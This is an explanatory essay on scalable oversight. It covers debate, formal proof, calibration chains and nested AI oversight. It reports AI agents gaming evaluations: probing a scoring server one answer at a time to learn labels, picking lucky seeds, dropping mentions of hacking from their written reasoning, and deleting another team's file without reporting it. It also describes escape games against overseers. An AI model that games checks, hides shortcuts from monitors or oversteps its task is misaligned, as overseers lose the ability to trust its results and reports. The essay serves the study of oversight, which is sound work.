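*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single model arguing for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. Random guessing would score about 50%, so 57.6% is a modest result. Combining people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

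Debate helped less when models acted as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but three other commercial models showed no clear change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that chance does not explain. When the researchers told half the judges to start with a true belief and the rest to start with a false one, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly improved among the commercial models.

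Improvement over the judge's first guess is a low standard, because an overseer could also just accept the stronger model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a model that answered three of the four correctly, and they knew it was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%.

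The model was wrong 192 times, once for each participant. People got the right answer in 72 of these cases but went wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions where the model was right, a trade-off the total doesn't show. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped people when the model was wrong but made no clear difference overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

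### Cooperation and weak critics

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced debate with cooperation. Two expert models that disagree try to identify exactly where they disagree, and either may switch to the other's answer. The method was tested on 620 difficult questions on which exactly one expert was right at the start. Weak judges scored 19.6% alone, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after the experts cooperated. In a further test with one pair of experts, the weakest judges gained most from cooperation, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

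Weak judges did well here largely because they rarely had to settle a disagreement. The experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases. The better expert in each pair would have averaged 64.6% by itself, although the judge wouldn't have known which expert that was. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally reason honestly. If both experts settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will almost always accept it.

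A weak model's criticism can also help to train a stronger one. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, this raised accuracy on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 68.7%, and on 121 science questions from 38.2% to 42.7%. The 42.7% comes from the best of ten stages of training, and identifying that stage required an answer key. By the last stage, accuracy on the science questions had fallen to 39.3%.

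Some of the benefit may come from the chance to revise, whatever the critic says. In a test without training, the strong model made 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, and at least one was right 77.8% of the time. With critiques and revision, this rate rose to 90.8%. The researchers then gave every attempt the same critique, chosen where possible because it had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the rate was still 88.0%. On science questions, though, critiques raised the rate from 83.8% to 90.4%, but with harmful critiques it was only 83.3%.

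### Formal proof

A formal proof gives a weak overseer a much stronger guarantee. A person or an AI system writes the claim and its proof in a precise language, and a program called a proof assistant checks them. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has a small core program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".

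A tired reader might accept the step from *x* − (*y* − *z*) to *x* − *y* − *z*, but the kernel will reject it because the sign error breaks the rules. When *x* = 10, *y* = 5 and *z* = 2, the first expression equals 7 and the second equals 3.

An AI system may find a proof that no human can follow, but the kernel applies the same rules to it as to a student's exercise, so the prover's capability makes no difference. The overseer has to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on. She also has to review any extra assumptions in the proof, which Lean can list.

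A reader who has a formal proof can therefore leave the steps to the proof checker and concentrate on the statement, instead of looking for mistakes in every step herself.

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. A theorem about how many steps an algorithm needs depends on the definition of a "step". If the definition allowed unlimited work in one step, it would be trivial to prove that an algorithm is fast, but the proof would not apply to real computers. Familiar symbols can mislead too. In Lean, 3 - 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, because that type has no negative values. And if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is true but applies to nothing.

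Software has the same problem. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. She must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. As with the three plates, passing the check is conclusive only if nothing but the intended object can pass.

A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and an overseer can test it by checking whether it excludes programs she knows are bad, such as the one that returns an empty list. She can also have two people write the statement separately and ask for a proof that the two versions are equivalent. But the versions will still match if both people misunderstood the task in the same way.

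### Which safety claims have a formal version

A formal proof can cover every possible run of a program, which no number of tests can do. But it applies only to things that someone has described precisely, and safety often depends on things that nobody has described that way. The table compares three claims.

| Claim | What a proof could cover | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| This program never opens a network connection | Every run of the program | Whether the formal description of the operating system is accurate |
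| This medical pump never delivers more than 5 ml an hour | Every command that the software sends | Whether the pump and its sensors work as described |
| This model never helps anyone build a weapon | Very little without a formal definition of "helps" | Almost everything |

A neural network computes its output by arithmetic on its input, so "changing any pixel by less than 1% never changes this classifier's answer" is a formal claim, even if proving it for a large network may be very hard. "This assistant is honest" is not yet a formal claim, because honesty depends on what words mean, what the assistant has grounds to believe and what the user will understand.

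Proofs about oversight methods have the same limit. The work on doubly-efficient debate includes a Lean version of one of its theorems. Lean's kernel can confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but only experiments with people can show whether a human judge meets those assumptions.

Formal proof could help with the million lines of code that Burns and colleagues worried about. The overseer could ask the model to prove that its program never opens a network connection, without having to read the program or the proof. But the proof would protect her only against the dangers she had thought to list. If she forgot to mention her files, the program could delete them all and the proof would still be valid.

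## When the system being checked adapts to the check

An overseer can use a check to judge a finished answer or to train the model that wrote it. Training may improve the model, but it may also make the check less informative, because the model can learn to pass without getting better.

Machinists have much less trouble with this. The argument for the difference has four steps:

1. A high spot on a plate picks up colour because it is high. The machinist scrapes off the coloured metal, so the mark and the error disappear together.
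2. Training has no such direct access to a fault. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model writes, in whatever direction lowers the penalty.
3. A model can often lower the penalty either by no longer making a mistake or by making it in a form that the check misses.
4. A falling penalty therefore doesn't show that the mistakes have gone.

If a machinist wiped the colour off a plate without correcting the fault, the colour would come back the next time she rubbed the plates together. In a trained model, the sign of a fault may never come back, even if the fault remains.

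A systematic error in the comparator still ends up in the scraped plates, as it did when the machinist's way of pressing left all three slightly hollow. But the resulting error in the plates is only half as large, and scraping doesn't raise new bumps where the compound can't reach. Training can create new faults that the check misses, so the damage can be much larger.

### Correcting an error or only its signal

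Suppose a model makes 200 faults in 1,000 answers, and a check catches 70% of them, or 140. The overseer trains the model until the check finds nothing. Let *h* be the share of those 140 faults that turned into faults the check misses, instead of disappearing. The number left is

60 + 140*h*.

| *h* | Faults the check finds | Faults that remain | True fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 6% |
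| 0.25 | 0 | 95 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 130 | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 20% |

When *h* is 0, training has corrected every error that the check caught. When *h* is 1, training has corrected only the signal that the check responds to, and the model is as faulty as before.

Before training, the overseer could have divided the 140 faults she found by 0.7 and correctly estimated a total of 200. After training, the same calculation gives zero in every row, because the 70% detection rate applied to the old mix of faults and training has changed that mix.

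### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from 2025, found that GPT-4o with a simple prompt caught reward hacking in coding tasks much better when it could read the monitored model's reasoning than when it saw only that model's actions and outputs.

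This signal can deteriorate if training acts on it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

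If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how often the model hacked, there were about 126 hacks later for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't suggest that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since ordinary training on tasks with loopholes can also produce it. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

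That policy may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting far from its original outputs. The models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. The penalty probably favoured such reasoning because it was closer to what the models wrote before training, even though nobody intended to punish mentions of hacking.

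Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning, and overseers may find this out late. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

### How the automated researchers exploited their score

A system can also adapt to a check by searching for ways to pass it, with no change to its parameters. The AI agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 in Anthropic's study did this. Wen and colleagues wanted methods by which a strong model learns from a weak one, but the agents found several ways to raise the score without any such learning:

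- On the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. One agent ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.
- For the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from many models so that no single model's style would give the answers away. An agent grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct code.
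- Agents also wrote tests for the code and ran them, which revealed the right labels directly.

Other exploits used the scoring server. Each training run depends partly on random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines, so some runs score higher by luck. Suppose luck shifts scores with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 runs will then score about 1.9 points above the average. If teacher and ceiling are 20 points apart, picking that run adds about 0.09 to the PGR, and if the run was lucky only on those particular test questions, the gain would disappear on a new test. In an extreme case, an agent used the winning model to train the next generation and repeated the process.

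Agents could even work out correct labels from the score. They submitted a set of predictions, changed one answer and submitted again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. With 1,000 questions and the same 20-point gap, one answer changes the PGR by 0.005. The agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about, which takes as few as six submissions.

Limiting submissions therefore helps little. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed these exploits only when it was as tight as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same exploits.

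Harder or less familiar test questions didn't expose all the exploits either. Some methods that relied on patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on test sets meant to differ from the training data, presumably because those sets contained the same patterns and so the shortcuts still worked.

Anthropic disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the exploits, and the agents found new ones each time the researchers patched the setup. An overseer who keeps finding unexpected exploits has some reason to think that others remain.

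An exploit can also still spread after it is rejected, unlike metal that has been scraped away. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, many of which could see their teammates' earlier work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The habit also carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen no earlier work. An overseer who catches a cheat should therefore also remove it from any record that other agents can read.

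### How much models differ

Even if models can adapt to a check, not all of them will necessarily do so often. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

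| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Evidently, a model can be made capable without cheating frequently.

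A low cheating rate includes only the cheating that was detected. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to check the full record of each run for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. If a developer has trained a model against similar tests, a low rate could mean that the model rarely cheats or that it cheats in less recognisable ways. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it more likely that a low rate reflects rare cheating.

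The rate also depends on how the task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave an OpenAI Astra model a test of its "ability to play chess", with a chess engine available on the computer. The model used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking, and the model used the engine in none of five runs. Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, so using the engine may not have been cheating. But the definition may also have made the purpose of the test more obvious. Five runs are too few to estimate the new rate precisely, since a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of using it in none of them.

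### Keeping some checks out of training

One response is to hold out a check by never using its results to train the model. The counterpart in machining is the final inspection of a plate after scraping, which an inspector can do with an autocollimator. She moves a mirror mounted on two feet along the plate's edges, centre lines and diagonals, and reads the mirror's tilt at each step. If the feet are 100 mm apart, a tilt of 2 arcseconds means that one foot is about 1 micrometre higher than the other. She can add up these height differences to find the shape of each line.

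The survey doesn't depend on how well the plate fits another plate, so it can reveal a saddle that passed the unturned comparisons. The saddle's edges and centre lines are straight, but the ends of one diagonal are, say, 6 micrometres higher than the middle, and the ends of the other are 6 micrometres lower. The survey can miss a small hollow between the surveyed lines, but scraping doesn't tend to move hollows there.

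For a trained model, a held-out check also has to catch faults that the first check can no longer detect because of training. Suppose the overseer in the numerical example has a second check that catches half of all faults, including half of those that the first check misses. It would find 100 faults before training. After training, it would find 30 if *h* is 0, 65 if *h* is 0.5 and 100 if *h* is 1. Doubling each number gives the correct total number of faults, although the first check finds none in any of the three cases after training.

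This works only if the two checks have different weaknesses. If the second check catches just 10% of the 60, 130 or 200 faults that the first one misses, it will find 6, 13 or 20. An overseer who doubled those counts would estimate only 12, 26 or 40 faults.

The held-out results must also not influence the decisions that shape the model. This is hard to arrange, because an overseer who finds a problem will naturally want to fix it and test again. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes fixing and retesting in this way, using perhaps half a dozen largely independent checks, such as examining a model's internals, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. Whenever a check gives a warning, the developers look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. The essay acknowledges that each round selects for models that can pass the checks.

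The danger that a passing model is unsound depends on how often training produces a sound one. Suppose the checks pass every sound model and miss 10% of unsound ones. If half of all attempts are sound, 50 sound models and 5 unsound ones will pass out of every 100 attempts, so about 9% of the passing models are unsound. If only one attempt in 100 is sound, the same checks pass about ten unsound models for every sound one, and about 91% of the passing models are unsound. A long series of failures before the first pass is a sign that sound models may be rare.

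*Putting up Bumpers* suggests that developers with excellent and varied checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that even a handful of rounds could lead to failure if they have only two or three checks. It also limits the proposal to systems of roughly human ability. A system far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways around the checks that no human tester had thought of.

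### Varying the checks

An overseer can also choose her checks at random after the model has answered, as she chooses the column *r* in Freivalds' test. Suppose three of her ten checks catch a certain fault. One check chosen at random misses it 70% of the time, but five chosen independently all miss it only 17% of the time, so a model that has adapted to one check will probably fail another.

A fault that shows up in none of the ten tests will always pass, however often she changes the check. If she trains the model on all ten, these faults are the most likely to remain. Varying the check also works only if the model can't recognise the whole set as tests and behave differently in ordinary use.

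Comparing two versions of a check can be informative. An overseer who used only Hoang's second wording would have seen no engine use. The two wordings together show that the model's behaviour depends on how precisely the rule is worded.

### Checks that only correct work can pass

Adaptation is harmless if the only way to pass is to do the work correctly. Most software tests don't meet this standard. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that squares numbers, then tests it on 2, 3 and 5. A program that has stored the answers 4, 9 and 25, and returns 0 for everything else, will pass. A hidden test on 7 would expose this program but could miss one that fails only on larger numbers. Requiring a proof that the program gives the right answer for every input would rule out both.

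If a proof checker is sound, training a model harder to pass it makes the model better at proving things. This assumes that the formal requirement includes everything the overseer cares about. An omission that would rarely matter with an honest programmer becomes more serious under training, because training rewards any program that meets the written requirement, including an easy one that nobody wanted. The overseer therefore has to write the requirement more carefully the harder she trains the model against it.

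When there is no such requirement, people can inspect how a system got its result. Anthropic recommends this for automated researchers, along with evaluations the researchers can't tamper with. A method that always chooses the most common answer can earn a high score, but anyone who reads it can see that it doesn't learn from a weak teacher.

Inspection depends on people being able to follow the method. Wen and colleagues say that understanding the agents' methods still takes them far less time than inventing them would. They expect this to change if developers reward only results, and suggest training the agents to make their work easier to understand. But the agents might then learn to write explanations that readers find clear and convincing, whether or not the explanations match what the method does.

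## Whether accuracy grows or decays over successive generations

An overseer who has checked one model will soon have to check its replacement, which will probably be more capable. Several research plans would have each generation of AI check the next, so the last systems could be many steps away from anything a person has examined. Metrologists face a similar problem when they calibrate one standard against another, and they know how the errors grow.

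### Calibration chains

Most factories compare their gauges with a national standard only indirectly. A national institute calibrates a laboratory's best gauge block, the laboratory uses that block to calibrate a factory's, and the factory uses its block to check the gauges on the shop floor. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) explain in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* that a result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference.

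Let u₀ be the standard uncertainty of the first reference and u_c the uncertainty that each comparison adds. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so after *n* copies the uncertainty is

u_n = √(u₀² + *n*u_c²).

With u₀ = 0.1 micrometres and u_c = 0.2, the uncertainty is √0.17, or about 0.41 micrometres, after four copies and about 2 after a hundred. It grows fairly slowly because random errors partly cancel. If every comparison instead erred by 0.2 micrometres in the same direction, the errors would add up to 0.8 after four copies and 20 after a hundred. Good documentation doesn't prevent this, and NIST warns in its policy that traceability alone doesn't make a result accurate enough for a particular job.

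A self-proving method removes the inherited term, u₀. A workshop that made every new set of plates by the full three-plate method, with a comparator good to 0.2 micrometres, would make each plate flat to about 0.17 micrometres (the 0.87*r* limit), however many sets came before it. But a saddle-shaped error would remain after any number of rounds if nobody rotated the plates.

Some procedures correct part of the inherited error and pass on the rest. Let *k* be the share that survives each generation. Then

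u²(next) = *k*²u²(now) + u_c².

The table starts from the same 0.1 micrometres and adds 0.2 in each generation.

| *k* | What happens to the inherited error | After 4 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed completely | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Halved | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 | Copied | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | Amplified by 10% | 0.49 | 2.98 |

When *k* is below 1, the uncertainty settles at u_c/√(1 − *k*²), whatever its starting value. With *k* = 0.5, a series that began with an uncertainty of 5 micrometres would also end up at about 0.23 micrometres. So accuracy can grow over the generations, but only if each one removes some of the error it inherits and adds little of its own.

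### The 4:1 rule

Calibration laboratories traditionally use a reference about four times as accurate as the instrument they are testing. Morehouse's *Why a 4:1 TUR is Not Enough* follows an American standard in formally defining this ratio as the full width of the tolerance divided by twice the 95% uncertainty of the calibration. If a gauge has a tolerance of ±1 micrometre and the calibration uncertainty is ±0.25 micrometres, the ratio is 2/0.5 = 4.

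The rule dates from the US Navy's missile programmes. SIMCO's *What the 4:1 Calibration Ratio Was Meant to Do* traces it to an October 1955 memorandum by Jerry Hayes. Hayes wanted to limit the risk of accepting a faulty instrument to 1%, but according to Morehouse's *NCSLI 2024 Decision Rules* (2024), calculating that risk with slide rules was too laborious, so the Navy adopted a fixed ratio.

The 4:1 ratio achieves Hayes's target under favourable conditions. If the errors follow a normal distribution and 95% of instruments are within tolerance before the test, about 0.9% of all those tested will be faulty and pass anyway. If only half are within tolerance, this rises to about 2.1%, and roughly one in 24 of the instruments that pass will be faulty. A NASA handbook says the risk depends heavily on the share of instruments that are good before testing. Under the American standard, the preferred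 method is now for laboratories to estimate the risk directly and keep it below 2%. The standard allows the 4:1 ratio when such an estimate isn't practical (Morehouse, 2021).

If every link needs a 4:1 accuracy ratio, the reference at the top of a four-link chain has to be 256 times as accurate as the gauge at the bottom. Calibration therefore runs from better instruments to worse ones. A chain of AI overseers would have to run from weaker models to stronger ones, so its overseers couldn't meet the 4:1 ratio. If the analogy with metrology supports such a chain at all, it can only do so through self-proving methods, which need no better reference because comparing the objects with one another reveals their errors.

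### Passing trust from one model to the next

In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check a stronger one still. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Agent N and human researchers estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. As the agents improve, people do less of the work.

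Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses going further by letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. It suggests doing this with AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed. So far these are mostly plans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods, generally called scalable oversight protocols, in production.

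A step in such a chain only copies trust if the old model's approval is the only evidence for the new model. Any fault that the old model shares or can't detect passes to the new one, and the old model's mistakes in checking add further errors. If the new model must also pass tests whose answers come from outside the chain, the step re-establishes trust, but only in the abilities those tests cover.

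A model that will oversee others also has to meet a higher standard than one that only does ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if Agent N+1 will do safety research, the assessment must also cover whether people and agents will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. A workshop likewise has to check a gauge block more carefully if it will use the block to calibrate others, because any error in it will spread to all of them.

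### Measuring oversight with Elo ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on nested oversight using Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. For an overseer rated E_G and an opponent rated E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

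Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

The researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They plotted these ratings against the model's general Elo, from a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, and fitted lines to the results. They used the lines to estimate how an overseer would do against an opponent with a given lead in general ability. The table shows the estimates for a lead of 400 Elo points.

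| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These figures are for the best number of intermediate overseers, and success rates fall further against stronger systems. The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

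The games only loosely resemble real oversight. The hidden changes to programs had to get past automated tests, and people could often spot them easily. Stronger models scored better at this game because more of their changes worked, not because they hid them better. In Wargames, the models described their plans to a third model, which decided whether the AI had escaped, so no model had to carry out a plan. The debaters always opposed each other, whereas real systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The opponents, all since superseded by newer models, were deceptive because they were prompted to be. The percentages are therefore poor predictions for any real system, but the model behind them helps to show when intermediate overseers are useful.

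### How many steps to take

To oversee a much stronger system, Engels and colleagues divide the gap into *n* equal steps and multiply the chances of success, since every step has to succeed. Let *D* be the whole gap in general Elo, and *A* the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general ability. If the game ratings rise point for point with general Elo, the opponent's lead at each step is

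*D*/*n* − *A*.

The table shows what happens when *D* is 800 and *A* is 400.

| Steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps help at first because each is easier. But an overseer with a 400-point advantage still loses 9% of the time to an opponent of equal ability, so even the smallest step carries at least that risk. With more than four steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of making each step easier.

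Intermediate overseers don't help without an advantage at equal ability. When *A* is zero, one step across the 800-point gap succeeds 1.0% of the time and two steps succeed 0.8% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case. A developer who wants to use nested oversight should therefore look first for tasks in which checking has a large built-in advantage.

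Failures of oversight may also accumulate differently from errors in length. A block that is too long can offset an earlier one that was too short, but a later success may not undo an escape. If each generation has a 5% chance of escaping control permanently, and the steps are independent, the chance that people are still in control falls below one half after 14 generations. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make the result better or worse.

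### A chain of students that learn chess

Weak-to-strong training can also run in a chain, with each student becoming the next teacher. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tried this on chess puzzles. They started with a model of 0.6 billion parameters that solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles and ended with one of 14 billion. At each stage they discarded labels that were likely to be wrong:

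1. They had the teacher answer a set of puzzles with known solutions.
2. They trained a small network, the trust function, to predict from the teacher's internal state whether its answer was right.
3. They had the teacher label new puzzles and kept the labels with the highest trust scores.
4. They trained a larger student on those labels, and the student became the next teacher.

About 95% of the labels that the filter kept from the smallest model were right. The table shows how many puzzles the largest student solved after different kinds of training.

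| Source of the labels | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Smallest model, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| Chain of models, unfiltered | 39.1% |
| Correct solutions | 40.0% |
| Smallest model, filtered | 44.1% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, filtered | 46.1% |
| Chain of models, filtered | 48.2% |

The filtered chain beat a single filtered step by 4.1 points, while the unfiltered chain beat a single unfiltered step by 1.0. Even the unfiltered chain can gain because, as Li and Cai showed, a student model inherits only the errors it can represent, unlike a calibration copy.

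Training on filtered labels also beat training on the correct solutions, mainly because the filter selected better puzzles to learn from. When the researchers kept the puzzles selected from the smallest model's labels but replaced those labels with the official solutions, the largest student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the filtered labels. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain the largest student's result, because it scored only 35.9% when trained on unfiltered labels for puzzles of the same difficulty.

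This is the best evidence so far that gains can build up over several generations, though the researchers tested the chain only on chess puzzles. Each new teacher also needs its own trust function, because a trust function uses one particular teacher's internal states, and training each one requires puzzles with known solutions. The researchers found that trust functions become less reliable when the form of the task changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

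An overseer who has some correct answers from the new task can also limit the share of wrong labels she accepts. Suppose she chooses a minimum trust score in advance, checks 500 labels that score above it, and finds that 3% are wrong. A standard statistical bound adds √(ln 20/1,000), or about 5.5 percentage points, so she can be 95% confident that fewer than 8.5% of such labels are wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, however, chose the minimum score using the same labels they used to calculate the bound, which weakens the guarantee.

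### The case for small steps

AI developers would like to apply the same idea to alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* defends this plan against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. According to the essay, people need to align only the first system in the series, which need not be much smarter than they are. They might start with an agent that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months, then ask it to build one they can trust with 24-month tasks, and so on. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable successor.

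The essay suggests two ways for a 12-month agent to check a 24-month one. Many copies of the weaker agent could work together to grade the stronger one, or the weaker agent could set problems it already has the answers to, such as forecasting questions about past events. Supporters of small steps add that agents could watch for drift. A varied group of agents that tended to go wrong in different ways might notice and repair one another's faults.

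The essay describes the hoped-for result as a "basin of instruction following", in which a partly aligned system builds a better aligned one. In the calibration model, this means *k* is below 1. Making the step small doesn't guarantee this, because a workshop that copies a gauge onto an almost identical one still passes on the whole error and adds some more. Small steps help if they let the overseer find and correct faults that she would miss in a larger step.

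### The charge that errors compound

Readers of the essay objected that it assumes what it needs to prove. One wrote that oversight depends on a sharp overseer, which people lack. The same reader recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because human graders couldn't tell the difference. Arguments for alignment plans, the reader warned, could mislead people in the same way. Another noted that programmers can check automatically whether a model has tampered with a test, but have no such check for whether a change to an AI makes it more trustworthy.

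Bowkis and colleagues develop this objection without assuming that any agent is scheming. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers fail to catch. For a mistake that no reviewer can detect, *k* is at least 1, however small the steps are. *k* could be higher if agents start designing the measures of success. A flaw in such a measure would spread to all the research that uses it, and each new generation would learn to exploit it further.

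Shared errors also weaken mutual checking. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a new agent safe but rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 20% chance of passing any one study. If the studies err independently, it will pass all ten about once in 10 million times. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that lets unsafe agents pass every study, the chance of passing all ten is at least 5%. The studies' errors then resemble those of comparisons that all err in the same direction.

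An overseer can verify proofs and forecasts about past events at any point in the chain, however capable the model is, so the charge that nobody can verify the result is too broad. But she can't safely test whether a model would behave well given the chance to take control, and has to infer this from other evidence. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes the alignment researcher Seth Herd, who argues that good behaviour in limited assistant roles is very weak evidence of how more capable systems would behave when working independently.

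Finding an error late also does more harm in alignment research than in metrology. When a laboratory finds that a test instrument has drifted, it can go back to the items the instrument passed, and NASA's handbook gives a method for estimating the chance that some of them were bad. Most sciences similarly correct mistakes when later results expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

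Neither side has measured *k* for the errors that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would help, such as having non-experts supervise agents on problems that experts can judge, or having agents continue research projects whose results people already know. A researcher could run such an experiment over several generations and use the known answers to check whether a planted error shrinks or spreads. In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers that each try to fix one known alignment failure, such as deception, with an objective benchmark to test whether the fix works. The benchmark gives them an outside reference, but only for failures people already know how to measure.
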